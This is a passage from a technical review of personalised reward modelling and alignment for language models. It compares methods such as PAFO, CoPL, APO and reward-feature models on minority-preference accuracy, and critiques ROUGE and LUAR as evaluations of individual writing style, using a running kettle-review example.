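The problem is easier to see in reward models, because researchers can measure their accuracy separately for users with common and rare preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this on two datasets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users has a different mixture of preferences, and the minority is the 15% whose choices the other users would agree with least often. In DSP, 500 users each prefer one of five styles. Two styles together account for 85% of users, and the other three account for 5% each.

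Their method, PAFO, aims to help minority users without making the model worse for the majority:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's data.
2. Continue training a copy of it on each minority group's data, which gives a specialist for each group.
3. Train a single model to match the specialist for each user's group, while also fitting the users' actual choices.

The final model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. Its accuracy at predicting choices, with that of four other methods, was:

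| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| P-RLHF, minority weighted more | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

On DSP, the shared reward model predicted minority users' preferences correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It had often learned the opposite of what they preferred, as with the reward of 0.44 in the kettle example. Personalising the model doesn't always help. GPO, which learns a representation of each user, did little better than the shared model on DSP and much worse on Personal-LLM.

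P-RLHF, Li and colleagues' method that gives each user a learned vector, made up most of the difference. Zhao and colleagues built PAFO on top of it and gained about five more points for minority users on each dataset. The evidence that PAFO beats simply weighting the minority more heavily is weaker, because on Personal-LLM it made only five more correct predictions out of 300, and the tested weights went no higher than 1.3.

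A shared model is still less accurate for minority users than a specialist model trained only on minority data in the second step. The specialists raised minority accuracy to 86.67% on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP, but cut majority accuracy to 74.47% and 49.41%. PAFO protected the majority but achieved only about a third of the specialists' gain for minority users.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, divided 60 simulated raters into three groups of 20 and found that a pooled reward model was right 56.2% of the time for one group and about 40% for the other two. They call the first group the majority, although it was no larger than the others. The result is therefore weak evidence about majorities, but it suggests that pooling can favour one group for reasons other than its size.

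### When averaging is the better choice

People's choices don't always reflect a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators' answers as ranging from strong evidence of a preference to no evidence at all. If users' answers differ only by chance, a personalised model learns the noise, whereas averaging across users removes it.

The kettle example shows the trade-off. Suppose the shop gives each customer whichever draft she picked more often. The table shows how many customers would get the wrong draft:

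| Method | Majority wrong | Minority wrong | All customers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice per customer | 26.9% | 11.9% | 23.9% |
| Three choices per customer | 17.8% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| Five choices per customer | 12.4% | 1.4% | 10.2% |
| Pool everyone's choices | 0% | 100% | 20.0% |

With one choice from each customer, pooling makes fewer mistakes overall than personalising, but every mistake falls on the minority. With three choices each, personalising makes fewer mistakes overall. With real data, personalising would probably need more choices per customer to do better than pooling, because a customer's choices usually concern different products and say less about the next one. If every customer preferred A with a gap of 1, pooling would make no mistakes, while personalising from five choices each would still get the preference wrong for 12.4% of customers.

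With anonymous data, a trainer can't tell whether an even split means that everyone is undecided, that there are two firm camps, or that people had no preference and the form made them choose. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking some people the same question twice and letting people decline to choose. Under their rule, the trainer averages if there is little lasting disagreement, personalises if there is a lot, and asks for more information if many people decline. They have tested this rule only on synthetic data so far.

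Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a model's answer about whether a kettle with a frayed cord is safe to use shouldn't depend on whether the customer likes cheerful answers. But averaging preferences is a poor way to set such a standard, because if most customers prefer false reassurance, the average will favour it. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine people's preferences as a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

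## Learning from other users while keeping a part for each user

Partial pooling is a compromise between training on everyone's choices together and training on one person's alone. It uses everyone's data to estimate what people have in common and each person's own data to estimate how she differs, giving more weight to those differences as her data grow.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the shop wants to estimate, on a numerical scale, how blunt the woman with the kettle likes a review to be. Each of her choices gives her true taste plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. The average of $n = 20$ choices has an expected squared error of 1/20 = 0.05. The shop could instead assume she has the average customer's taste. With enough customers, that average contains almost no noise, so its expected squared error is the variance in taste between customers, $\tau^2$.

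A mix of the two does better than either. The best weight on her own average, and the resulting error, are

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}, \qquad \text{error} = w\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

| Variance between customers | Error of her own average | Error of everyone's average | Error of the best mix | Weight on her own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 80% |

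The average across all customers is better than her own average when customers are much alike, but four times worse when they differ. As data accumulate, her own average becomes the better one, after 50 choices in the first row and after five in the second.

These errors are averages over all customers, and the mix can still be worse for an unusual customer. If her true taste differs from the average by $d$, the mix has a larger error than her own data alone whenever $d^2 > 2\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. If tastes follow a normal curve, this applies to about 3% of customers in the first row and 13% in the second. In both rows, a customer three standard deviations from the average gets roughly double the error she would get from her own data alone, so partial pooling reduces the majority's influence but doesn't remove it.

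The weight also has to suit the data. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer scoring rules from a user's past choices, then adds the average score from her rules to the average score from similar users' rules. The two averages count equally, however much data she has supplied. In the kettle example, an equal mix has an error of 0.0175 in the first row but 0.0625 in the second, which is worse than using her data alone. Choosing similar users should reduce the variance and make an equal mix safer. The paper reports a gain of about 3% from the procedure, though part of it may come from sampling several sets of rules for the user herself.

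### Shared reward features with personal weights

People's tastes in reviews differ in many ways at once. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, therefore give each response a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, which is the same for everyone, and each user $h$ a list of weights $w_h$:

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, w_h \rangle = \sum_k \phi_k(x,y)\, w_{h,k}$$

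(PrefMoE's residuals separate the shared and personal parts by addition instead.) Suppose there are two features, bluntness and warmth. The chatty draft of the kettle review scores (0.2, 0.9), and the draft that opens with the complaint scores (0.8, 0.3). For a customer with weights (0.5, 1.5), the drafts' rewards are 1.45 and 0.85, so that customer prefers the chatty draft. The woman's weights are (2, 0.5), which make the rewards 0.85 and 1.75, so she prefers the draft that opens with the complaint.

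Training learns both the features and each rater's weights from ordinary comparisons, so nobody has to name the features. Each comparison needs only an anonymous label showing which rater made the choice. For a new user, the trainer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights. This is logistic regression with perhaps 32 weights, so a few dozen comparisons can be enough.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the method predicted about 70% of their choices. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary reward model was no better than leaving it unchanged. That model had learned its features without data on which user made each choice, and they apparently didn't capture the differences between users.

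The simulated users suit the method unusually well because their preferences are weighted sums of a few common features. When existing reward models stood in for users, the method still matched or beat the baselines in most cases, but its gains were smaller and less consistent than with the simulated users. It did no better than variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a hidden vector for each user from that user's choices. On a test with known users, the two scored 61.61% and 61.49%.

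Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the loss on the training data can be from the true loss over all users. With $m$ raters and $n$ comparisons from each, its main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same user, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from user to user. Suppose these are 0.10 and 0.02, and 100 raters supply one comparison each. The quantity under the root is then 0.0012. Asking the same raters for ten comparisons each lowers it to 0.0003, while asking 1,000 raters for one each lowers it to 0.00012.

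The bound is therefore best when a fixed number of comparisons is spread across as many raters as possible. This is hard to do fully in practice, because one comparison can't determine a rater's 32 weights. But the bound explains why collecting more and more data from the same few people stops helping.

### Passing preferences between similar users

When each user has made only a handful of choices, two users rarely judge the same responses. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares them indirectly. In one test, 10,000 simulated users each judge eight of 25,993 response pairs. Two random users have only about a 1 in 400 chance of having judged the same pair. But each user has judged a pair in common with about 25 others, who share pairs with hundreds more.

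CoPL turns these links into a graph. Every user and every response is a node with its own vector, and each choice links the user positively to the preferred response and negatively to the rejected one. The vectors then spread along the links. In each round, a user's vector $e_u$ becomes

$$e_u \leftarrow \psi\Big(W_0 e_u + \sum_{r \in \text{preferred}} \alpha_{ur}\big(W_1 e_r + W_2 (e_r \odot e_u)\big) + \sum_{r \in \text{rejected}} \beta_{ur}\big(W_3 e_r + W_4 (e_r \odot e_u)\big)\Big)$$

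Training learns the matrices $W$, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and $\psi$ is a non-linear function. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reduce the influence of nodes with many links. Response vectors change in the same way. If the woman and a stranger both preferred a blunt review of a saucepan, the stranger's other choices can influence her vector after a few rounds. Training adjusts everything so that $e_u \cdot e_r$ is higher for the responses each user preferred.

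The graph can score only the responses it contains, so Choi and colleagues also train a reward model that takes text as input. The model has one adapter shared by all users and eight others, one of which is selected using the user's vector. Because 10,000 users share these eight adapters, each is closer to a group adapter than a personal one.

CoPL needs no further training to add a new user. It gives her a weighted average of the vectors of existing users who preferred some of the same responses, with more weight on those whose vectors better predict her choices. Suppose she has made eight choices, and one user's vectors give each a probability of 0.7 while another's give each 0.5. At the simplest setting, the first user gets $(0.7/0.5)^8 \approx 15$ times as much weight.

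The hardest test had four groups of users who valued different qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness, and 16 comparisons from each user. The accuracies with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model were:

| Reward model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.15% | 55.65% |
| Best other personalised method | 57.21% | 57.07% |
| CoPL | 62.57% | 61.62% |
| Separate model for each true group | 61.52% | 61.33% |

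Almost all of the gain came from the graph. Replacing its vectors with ordinary learned ones lowered accuracy for known users to 56.75%, while removing the selectable adapters lowered it by only 0.3 points.

With two groups, the shared model was 61.82% accurate overall. It was right on 74.52% of the pairs that both groups judged alike, but on only 49.86% of those where they disagreed, which is no better than guessing. VPL did about the same. CoPL came close to the separate group models on the disputed pairs.

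All members of a group had the same priorities, though, so it was enough to work out which group a user belonged to. Real customers don't fall into such neat groups. The graph also predicted choices much more accurately than the text model, with 84% to 90% accuracy on responses it already contained. On new text, even the models trained on the true groups were only about 62% to 65% accurate. The main limit was probably the small model's ability to recognise honesty or helpfulness in a response, which more data about users wouldn't fix.

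### How one user's update can harm another

Another design trains one set of weights on data from multiple users, then adjusts a copy for each user with her own few examples. In federated training, each user's device computes an update from her data and sends only that update to a server, which averages the updates. The raw histories stay with their owners, which isn't possible with C-BPO.

Averaging can hurt individual users. Let $d_i$ be the step that user $i$'s data recommend, $\bar d$ the average of everyone's steps, and $b_i$ the direction that improves the model for her. The effect of the shared step on her is approximately

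$$\bar d \cdot b_i = d_i \cdot b_i + (\bar d - d_i)\cdot b_i$$

The first term is what she would gain from her own step. The second is the change from averaging in the other users' steps, which can be positive or negative. Suppose the model has two weights and the woman's step is (1, 0.2), which is also her best direction. Two other customers each have a step of (−0.8, 0.6), so the average of the three is (−0.2, 0.47). Her own step would have helped her by 1.04, but averaging changes that by −1.15, to −0.11, so the shared step makes the model slightly worse for her.

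Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, try to avoid this by averaging only compatible updates. Their method, APO, assumes that users want the same few qualities but weight them differently:

1. Each user computes her loss on every quality with the untrained weights, multiplied by how much she cares about it. APO groups users whose losses come out in the same order.
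2. It divides these groups further according to how each user's balance between the qualities needs to change.
3. The users in each group train a shared starting point together. APO limits how much a step can worsen one quality to improve another.
4. The users repeatedly adapt the starting point with a few examples, and the server changes it so that adaptation works better next time.

Yang and colleagues prove that a small enough shared step improves the balance for everyone in a group if each user's gain exceeds a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between the user's step and the average, and with the number of steps the user takes before averaging. In the example, the distance part of the penalty alone is 1.25, more than the woman's gain of 1.04, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a group of her and those two customers.

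In a pilot, 15 users had 20 examples each and wanted different mixtures of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers measured *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that the trained models match or exceed. If one model scored (0.9, 0.5) on two qualities and another scored (0.6, 0.8), their hypervolume would be 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63. Starting from jointly trained weights instead of random ones raised the pilot's hypervolume from 0.728 to 0.820. This is good evidence that a shared start helps, but not that grouping does, because almost any sensible training might beat a random start with so few examples.

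The main experiments separate the two better. With Llama 3.2 on a dataset about helpfulness and safety, the untuned model averaged 0.72 out of 1, ordinary federated averaging 0.76 and APO 0.83. DITTO, which uses no data from other users, scored 0.55, though its developers designed it for samples of a person's writing. APO beat federated averaging in all four combinations of model and dataset, but part of the gain comes from the fourth step. When Yang and colleagues changed only the grouping, using users' stated priorities instead, the average score fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

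These users differ in how they weight two or three named qualities, and a reward model did the scoring. Opening with the complaint isn't one of those qualities, so the results provide little evidence about learning how a person writes.

### Kang's diversity condition

All of these designs depend on the shared part being right. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks when users' choices contain enough information to correct it. The rewards have the same form as in the reward-feature model, $R_i(x,a) = \langle \lambda_i, \phi(x,a)\rangle$, with features $\phi$ and weights $\lambda_i$ for user $i$. In every round, a user chooses among sampled responses and the learner refits the features and all the weights. The user's *regret* is the reward she loses in that round because the model's top-ranked response isn't her best one.

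Consider a rival model whose weights are nearly right for every user but whose features are wrong by $g(x,a)$, badly enough to select the wrong response for someone. The average squared error that this causes in users' rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda_I \cdot g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\, g\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_I \lambda_I^\top\big]$$

The diversity condition requires this error to stay above some fixed positive number for all such rivals, however close their weights come to the true ones. In other words, users must be varied enough for their choices to reveal every error in the features that could change somebody's best response. Kang's theorem covers both cases:

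$$\text{condition holds} \;\Rightarrow\; \sup_T \text{Regret}(T) < \infty, \qquad \text{condition fails} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Regret}(T) \ge c\,\log T$$

Here Regret($T$) is the expected total regret after $T$ rounds. In the first case, it never exceeds a fixed limit, even for a simple learner that does not deliberately explore. In the second case, it keeps growing in the worst case for every learner in a broad class. With stored data, Kang proves that the number of comparisons needed to reduce the expected regret to $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

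The condition always holds if $G$ has full rank, meaning that the users' weights point in enough different directions to cover every feature. This requires at least as many users as features, so 32 features would need at least 32 customers. If every customer cared only about bluntness, their choices would contain no information about the humour feature. This would cause problems only when a customer who likes jokes arrived, and the theorem doesn't cover her because it applies to a fixed set of users.

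It also makes several other assumptions:

- Users choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model, or its version for several options, predicts from their rewards.
- The possible features and weights form a closed and bounded set that includes the true ones, and rewards change continuously with them (condition C1).
- Each user's best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin (condition C2).
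- The learner always finds the best fit to its data.

C2 is a strong assumption for writing, because changing one word of the best draft usually has almost no effect on its reward. Kang defends it by arguing that a model can treat imperceptible differences as ties.

The "only if" half of the theorem has a more serious problem, because C1 and C2 already imply the diversity condition. If the condition failed, there would be a sequence of rivals that still selected wrong responses even as their weights approached the true ones and their reward errors shrank towards zero. But C1 ensures that some of these rivals come arbitrarily close to the true reward for every relevant response. Once the difference is less than half of C2's margin, the rival must select the right response, which is a contradiction. The case with growing regret therefore never arises under the stated assumptions. Kang's result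 for stored data is consistent with this, since it assumes only C1 and C2.

Diversity still affects how much data learning takes. Kang's upper bound on total regret grows with $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the gap between how well the true model and the best-fitting harmful alternative explain users' choices. If the two explain those choices almost equally well, $\gamma$ is tiny and the bound is very large.

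Kang's online simulation used ten users and ten features, and regret levelled off well before the end of its 400,000 rounds. The simulation did not include a low-diversity population for comparison. Kang's diversity score adds up contributions from all directions, so it could be high even if one direction were missing.

### Accurate reward models that barely change the text

Kang's work was partly a response to disappointing results in an earlier paper. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested personalised reward models by using them to steer a language model as it generates text. At each step, the method adds $\lambda$ times a token's reward to its log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This avoids training a separate language model for each user.

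A reward model can rank two responses correctly and still steer badly. Rezk and colleagues therefore measure *policy accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the combined score puts the user's preferred response first:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[s(y_w^{(j)}) > s(y_l^{(j)})\big], \qquad s(y) = \sum_t \big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

In the earlier kettle example, the draft in the woman's manner had a log-probability of −120 before training and the gushing draft had −110. Suppose a reward model ranks them correctly, with totals of 2 and −1. With $\lambda$ at 1, the combined scores are −118 and −111, so the gushing draft still scores higher.

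The table compares reward accuracy with policy accuracy on TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries, and on PRISM. The language models had 1.7 billion and seven billion parameters respectively:

| Method | TL;DR, reward | TL;DR, policy | PRISM, reward | PRISM, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 73.67% | 60.34% | 77.94% | 64.51% |
| LoRE | 82.56% | 81.01% | 65.95% | 57.55% |
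| PReF | 65.27% | 49.65% | 74.34% | 59.23% |
| VPL | 68.67% | 60.67% | 68.35% | 63.79% |

On TL;DR, the language model had a policy accuracy of 64.60% without a reward model, and only LoRE improved on that. Across all the methods tested on TL;DR, Kendall's τ between the two measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. At 0.08, the two measures put a pair of methods in the same order only about 54% of the time.

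LoRE and PReF both combine shared features with personal weights, and Barreto and colleagues describe both as having the same architecture as their own model. LoRE had the best policy accuracy on TL;DR while PReF did no better than guessing, so the architecture doesn't guarantee success. However, Rezk and colleagues had to modify PReF to score single responses, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

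On PRISM, the shared reward model ranked pairs more accurately than every personalised one. But the main test used only one pair per new user, and the shared model's lead over the best personalised method shrank from 3.6 points to 1.8 on the full test set. VPL's policy accuracy was higher than the shared model's with the two smaller language models and lower with the two larger ones.

The third dataset, Pref-LaMP, also includes what users really wrote. It pairs a researcher's own paper title with the title of a similar paper. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the results were:

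| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 of new titles |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.46 |
| Shared reward model | 84.96% | 45.96 |
| LoRE | 65.60% | 45.97 |
| Eight of the user's own examples in the prompt | – | 48.90 |

A 19-point gap in reward accuracy made no difference to the titles. The shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 was only half a point higher. A reward model's scores are therefore almost no evidence of how well a method works when the same model steered it.

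Retrieval, which used no other users' preferences, gave the best result but worked only with larger models. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 39.95, below LoRE at 41.40 and the model with no personalisation at 40.32.

However, Pref-LaMP's pairs are a weak test of personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reader who knew nothing about the author could often tell which title fitted the abstract, and it's unsurprising that a shared model did well. How well ranking accuracy predicts the quality of generated text may also depend on the test pairs. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their benchmark predicts this quality better than accuracy on other benchmarks does. They used reward models to select among finished responses and to train a language model, whereas Rezk and colleagues used them to guide the choice of individual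 tokens.

### When personalised reward models gain most

Dong and colleagues found more benefit from personalisation in their comparison of eight methods on three datasets, where Li and colleagues' method came first and separate reward models second. But the size of the benefit depended on how much the users disagreed:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% disagree with the majority |
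|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, a dataset built from opposing preferences. Differences between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with real annotators, every method except retrieval did about as well as a single shared model. The simulated users in the other two datasets never contradict themselves, which makes personalisation look easier than it would be with real people.

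The amount of data per user helps explain why Dong and colleagues found larger gains than Rezk and colleagues. The datasets in the first comparison have thousands of comparisons for each of a few users. With partial pooling, that much data already gives a good estimate for each user, so other people's data can add only a little. This fits the gain of at most 6% over separate models. PRISM's training users supplied about 22 comparisons each, so noise could easily hide the differences between them.

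Dong and colleagues found that for new users with 30 to 300 comparisons, GPO performed nearly as well as a model trained on a user's full data. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user did only slightly better than using the shared model, perhaps because there were so few users to choose from. The GPO result is an average over users, and in the tests of PAFO, GPO served minority users badly. Even Li and colleagues' method only partly captured the choices of the one Personal-LLM user who usually disagreed with the majority, whereas a separate model captured them well.

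Retrieval's accuracy in this comparison was close to guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o also did no better than guessing when Barreto and colleagues showed them ten of a simulated user's choices. Retrieval may have succeeded on Pref-LaMP because the examples there are a researcher's past titles, which show directly how that researcher writes titles. When an example is a choice between two responses, the model has to work out what the user liked about the chosen one.

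### The cost to general ability

Personalising a reward model can also make it less accurate in general. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it on individual users' choices. Its accuracy on tests of those abilities fell by up to 20%. The losses were large after training on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the datasets where personalisation helped most, but accuracy stayed roughly stable after training on TL;DR.

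Each model learned from one person, so other users' data didn't cause this loss. Dong and colleagues list the methods that pool data as having the same weakness, but they ran their detailed test on the separate models, so it doesn't show whether a shared component would limit the damage. The test also measured how well reward models judge responses, not the quality of text generated using them. How much less safe or accurate that text would be depends on how strongly the reward model influences it, and in Rezk and colleagues' experiments that influence was often slight.

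## Whether higher scores mean more individual text

Most of the evidence for using other users' text as negatives consists of ROUGE scores, which measure shared wording rather than style.

### How a generic draft can win on ROUGE

Suppose the woman's real review of the kettle is: "The lid sticks. I have had this kettle for six months and it boils fast, but the lid still sticks." Two models draft it for her:

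| Draft | Words that match hers | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "I love this kettle! It boils fast and the lid is great. I have had it for months and it still works!" | 14 of 22 | 0.67 |
| "The lid jams. Half a year in, it heats water quickly, though opening it takes both hands." | 3 of 17 | 0.16 |

ROUGE-1 is twice the number of matching words divided by the combined length of the two texts in words. The second draft opens with the complaint, has no exclamation marks and is right about the lid. Anyone could have written the first draft, and it is wrong about the lid, but it scores four times as high because it uses words common in kettle reviews.

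Length alone can also change the score. In C-BPO's headline data, the target users' headlines are about a fifth longer than other people's. If a model scored 0.203, OPPU's result, with headlines as short as other people's, it would score about 0.223 with headlines as long as the target users' and the same share of matching words. That gain is larger than C-BPO's lead of 0.012 over OPPU on this task. Length probably doesn't explain C-BPO's lead, since OPPU trained on the same headlines, but a difference in length could produce a gap of that size.

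In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to ROUGE and METEOR, which they say measure overlap in content but not in style. The problem is worse for GAP-DPO, because Jin and colleagues use ROUGE to choose its training pairs as well as to test it.

Language models used as judges can have this weakness too. The judge that Qiu and colleagues used for DPL gives a high mark when a draft includes the main points and personal thoughts of the user's real review. Its scale does not mention sentence length, punctuation or tone.

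A method can raise its ROUGE score by learning a user's favourite phrases, but it can equally do so by better matching the topic, the format or the usual length, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more individual text.

### Comparing drafts with their target author

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) tested authorship more directly. Its main measure was LUAR, a model trained on millions of Reddit posts to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author. The LUAR score is the cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings, and a higher score means the texts are more likely to share an author.

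Sawant chose 50 bloggers and had a language model summarise five posts by each. Qwen 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, then wrote a new post from each summary in four ways:

- with no information about the blogger
- with five of the blogger's other posts in the prompt
- with a written profile of the blogger's style
- with some of the blogger's posts, posts by three other bloggers as styles to avoid, and statistics such as average sentence length

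This produced 1,000 posts. LUAR compared them with the bloggers' real writing, five posts at a time. A second language model judged whether each post could be by the same person as a real one, and whether it had five traits that the judge had found in the blogger's writing:

| Text compared with the blogger's writing | LUAR | Judged same author | Traits present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.484 | 22% | 38% |
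| Blogger's own posts in the prompt | 0.508 | 31% | 43% |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 29% | 54% |
| Other bloggers' posts as styles to avoid | 0.494 | 36% | 45% |
| Real posts by a different blogger | 0.626 | 7% | 39% |
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 30% | 43% |

All four methods scored below 0.626, the average similarity between two different human bloggers. LUAR seems reliable on these blogs, since it scored same-author pairs above different-author pairs 96% of the time when given five posts from each side. In a smaller test with another model, GLM-4, every method again scored below 0.626.

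The method that shows the model other bloggers' posts comes closest to using other users' text as negatives. It scored 0.010 above no personalisation and 0.014 below the method that used only the blogger's own posts. Each score has a margin of about 0.02, so the contrast showed no clear benefit. The judge accepted 36% of this method's output, the highest rate for any method, but only 30% of the blogger's own posts, so it was a poor guide to authorship.

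The trait scores have a similar fault. Posts written from a style profile had more of the blogger's supposed traits than the blogger's real posts did. A language model wrote the profile by listing striking features of the blogger's style, and the judge chose its traits in much the same way, so using the profile pushed the posts towards the judge's criteria. Those criteria were also unstable, because asking the judge again for a blogger's traits produced a largely different list.

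### Prompts that leak the author's style

Sawant first used the opening sentence of each real post as the prompt. With those prompts, the judge attributed 50% of the unpersonalised posts to the right blogger, compared with 22% when the prompts were neutral summaries. The 28-point difference came from the blogger's own vocabulary and punctuation in the prompt.

Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, adds that the leak reversed a comparison between methods. Adding the blogger's own posts lowered the trait score by 8 points when the prompts were opening sentences, but raised it by 5 when they were summaries.

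Benchmarks for personalised writing can contain similar leaks. LongLaMP's abstract-writing task gives the model the paper's title and keywords, which the paper's authors normally write themselves. Every method receives the same information, so the leak doesn't necessarily favour any of them, but it can make an unpersonalised model's output look more personalised than it is.

### What PersonalBench adds

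*PERSONALBENCH* reports the same experiment with the same scores, so it isn't an independent replication. Its most useful addition is a comparison with ROUGE-L, whose correlation with the other measures was at most 0.17, accounting for less than 3% of the variation. LUAR is much less reliable on single posts, which would weaken any correlation, but the result gives little reason to use ROUGE as a measure of authorship.

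In one sample, a blogger marked an anniversary with "let's take a Journey Inside My Mind" and a list of links to old posts. The model with the style profile opened with "Cheers!!!" and wrote about how quickly time passes. It copied the informality but not the blogger's way of putting a post together.

Wang and colleagues provide independent evidence from more than 400 authors. They gave language models five samples of an author's writing and a summary of what to write. They assessed the output with measures of style, a detector of machine-written text, and classifiers trained on the authors' real texts. The models imitated news articles and emails fairly well, but their blog and forum posts tended towards a generic tone. Adding more samples helped only a little.

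### Machine style and personal style

When a draft's LUAR score falls below 0.626, much of the shortfall may reflect how machine writing differs from human writing in general. The score doesn't mean that a reader would find the draft less like the blogger than a stranger's post. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) notes that style features learned from human authors can also separate machine-written text from human text. In Sawant's tests, posts by Qwen and GLM-4 had a similarity of 0.753 to each other, but only 0.45 to 0.49 to real posts.

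Sawant replies that LUAR does more than detect machine text, because its scores also reflected which blogger a generated post was meant to imitate. Among generated posts, pairs with the same target scored higher than pairs with different targets 92% of the time. Generated posts were also slightly closer to their target's real writing (0.497) than to another blogger's (0.459).

Some of that difference probably comes from topic. The 0.497 is an average over all four methods, including the one with no information about the blogger, which scored 0.484. If that method's posts also scored 0.459 against other bloggers' writing, then 0.025 of the 0.038 gap arose without any personalisation. The summaries would explain this, because they describe things the target blogger writes about.

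LUAR may also be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that LUAR's performance falls significantly when the domain changes substantially. Sawant's check on real blogs is reassuring, but LUAR was not trained on machine-written text, and the generated posts, unlike the real ones, were short pieces written to order.

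The larger gap in the evidence is that these tests cover only prompting, whereas OPPU and C-BPO change a model's weights. Sawant suggests that per-user adapters might shift a model's style further, but leaves this for future work. Sawant's two generators were also small by current standards, and newer models have since replaced the ones Wang and colleagues tested.

*Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) did test trained adapters, but for only one person, a scientist. The adapters were trained on 414 paragraphs from the scientist's papers to turn machine-edited paragraphs back into the scientist's own prose. A classifier gave the rewritten paragraphs a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's, close to its decision boundary. Measures such as sentence length and comma use barely moved toward the scientist's average. However, language models used as judges rated the rewrites about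 22% less machine-like.

Even that classifier didn't test for individuality. Chakravorty trained it to distinguish the scientist's paragraphs from machine paraphrases of them, without anyone else's writing for comparison, so a colleague's prose might have scored just as high. The papers also had co-authors, which makes the scientist's personal style harder to define.

### Whether the text suits the user

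A user may want a useful draft more than a copy of her style. The woman might gladly post a review that mentions the sticking lid, even if it doesn't open with the complaint. An authorship test would not measure that preference.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma and colleagues (a different group from C-BPO's developers) tried to measure fit to a user separately from general quality. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. A language model wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators then rated both. The ranges below are averages across three subject areas, on a scale from 1 to 5:

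| Quality rated | Answer that follows the list | Answer that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the user's list | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The answers differ far more in fit than in general quality, but those that follow the list also score 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on the general measures. That difference could help a reward model choose correctly without any information about the user.

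Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 98% to 99% of the time when given the user's list, and at most 76% of the time without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues regard the difference as the part that requires personal knowledge. But the answers were written from that list, so it works like an answer key, and a user's history may not contain enough information to reconstruct the list.

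Adding users' raw histories to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first turn the history into a predicted list restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

The benchmark predicts the quality of generated text only modestly, though better than two older benchmarks do. The rank correlation between its scores and text quality was 0.26 when reward models picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they guided training. The comparison covered only six reward models, so correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

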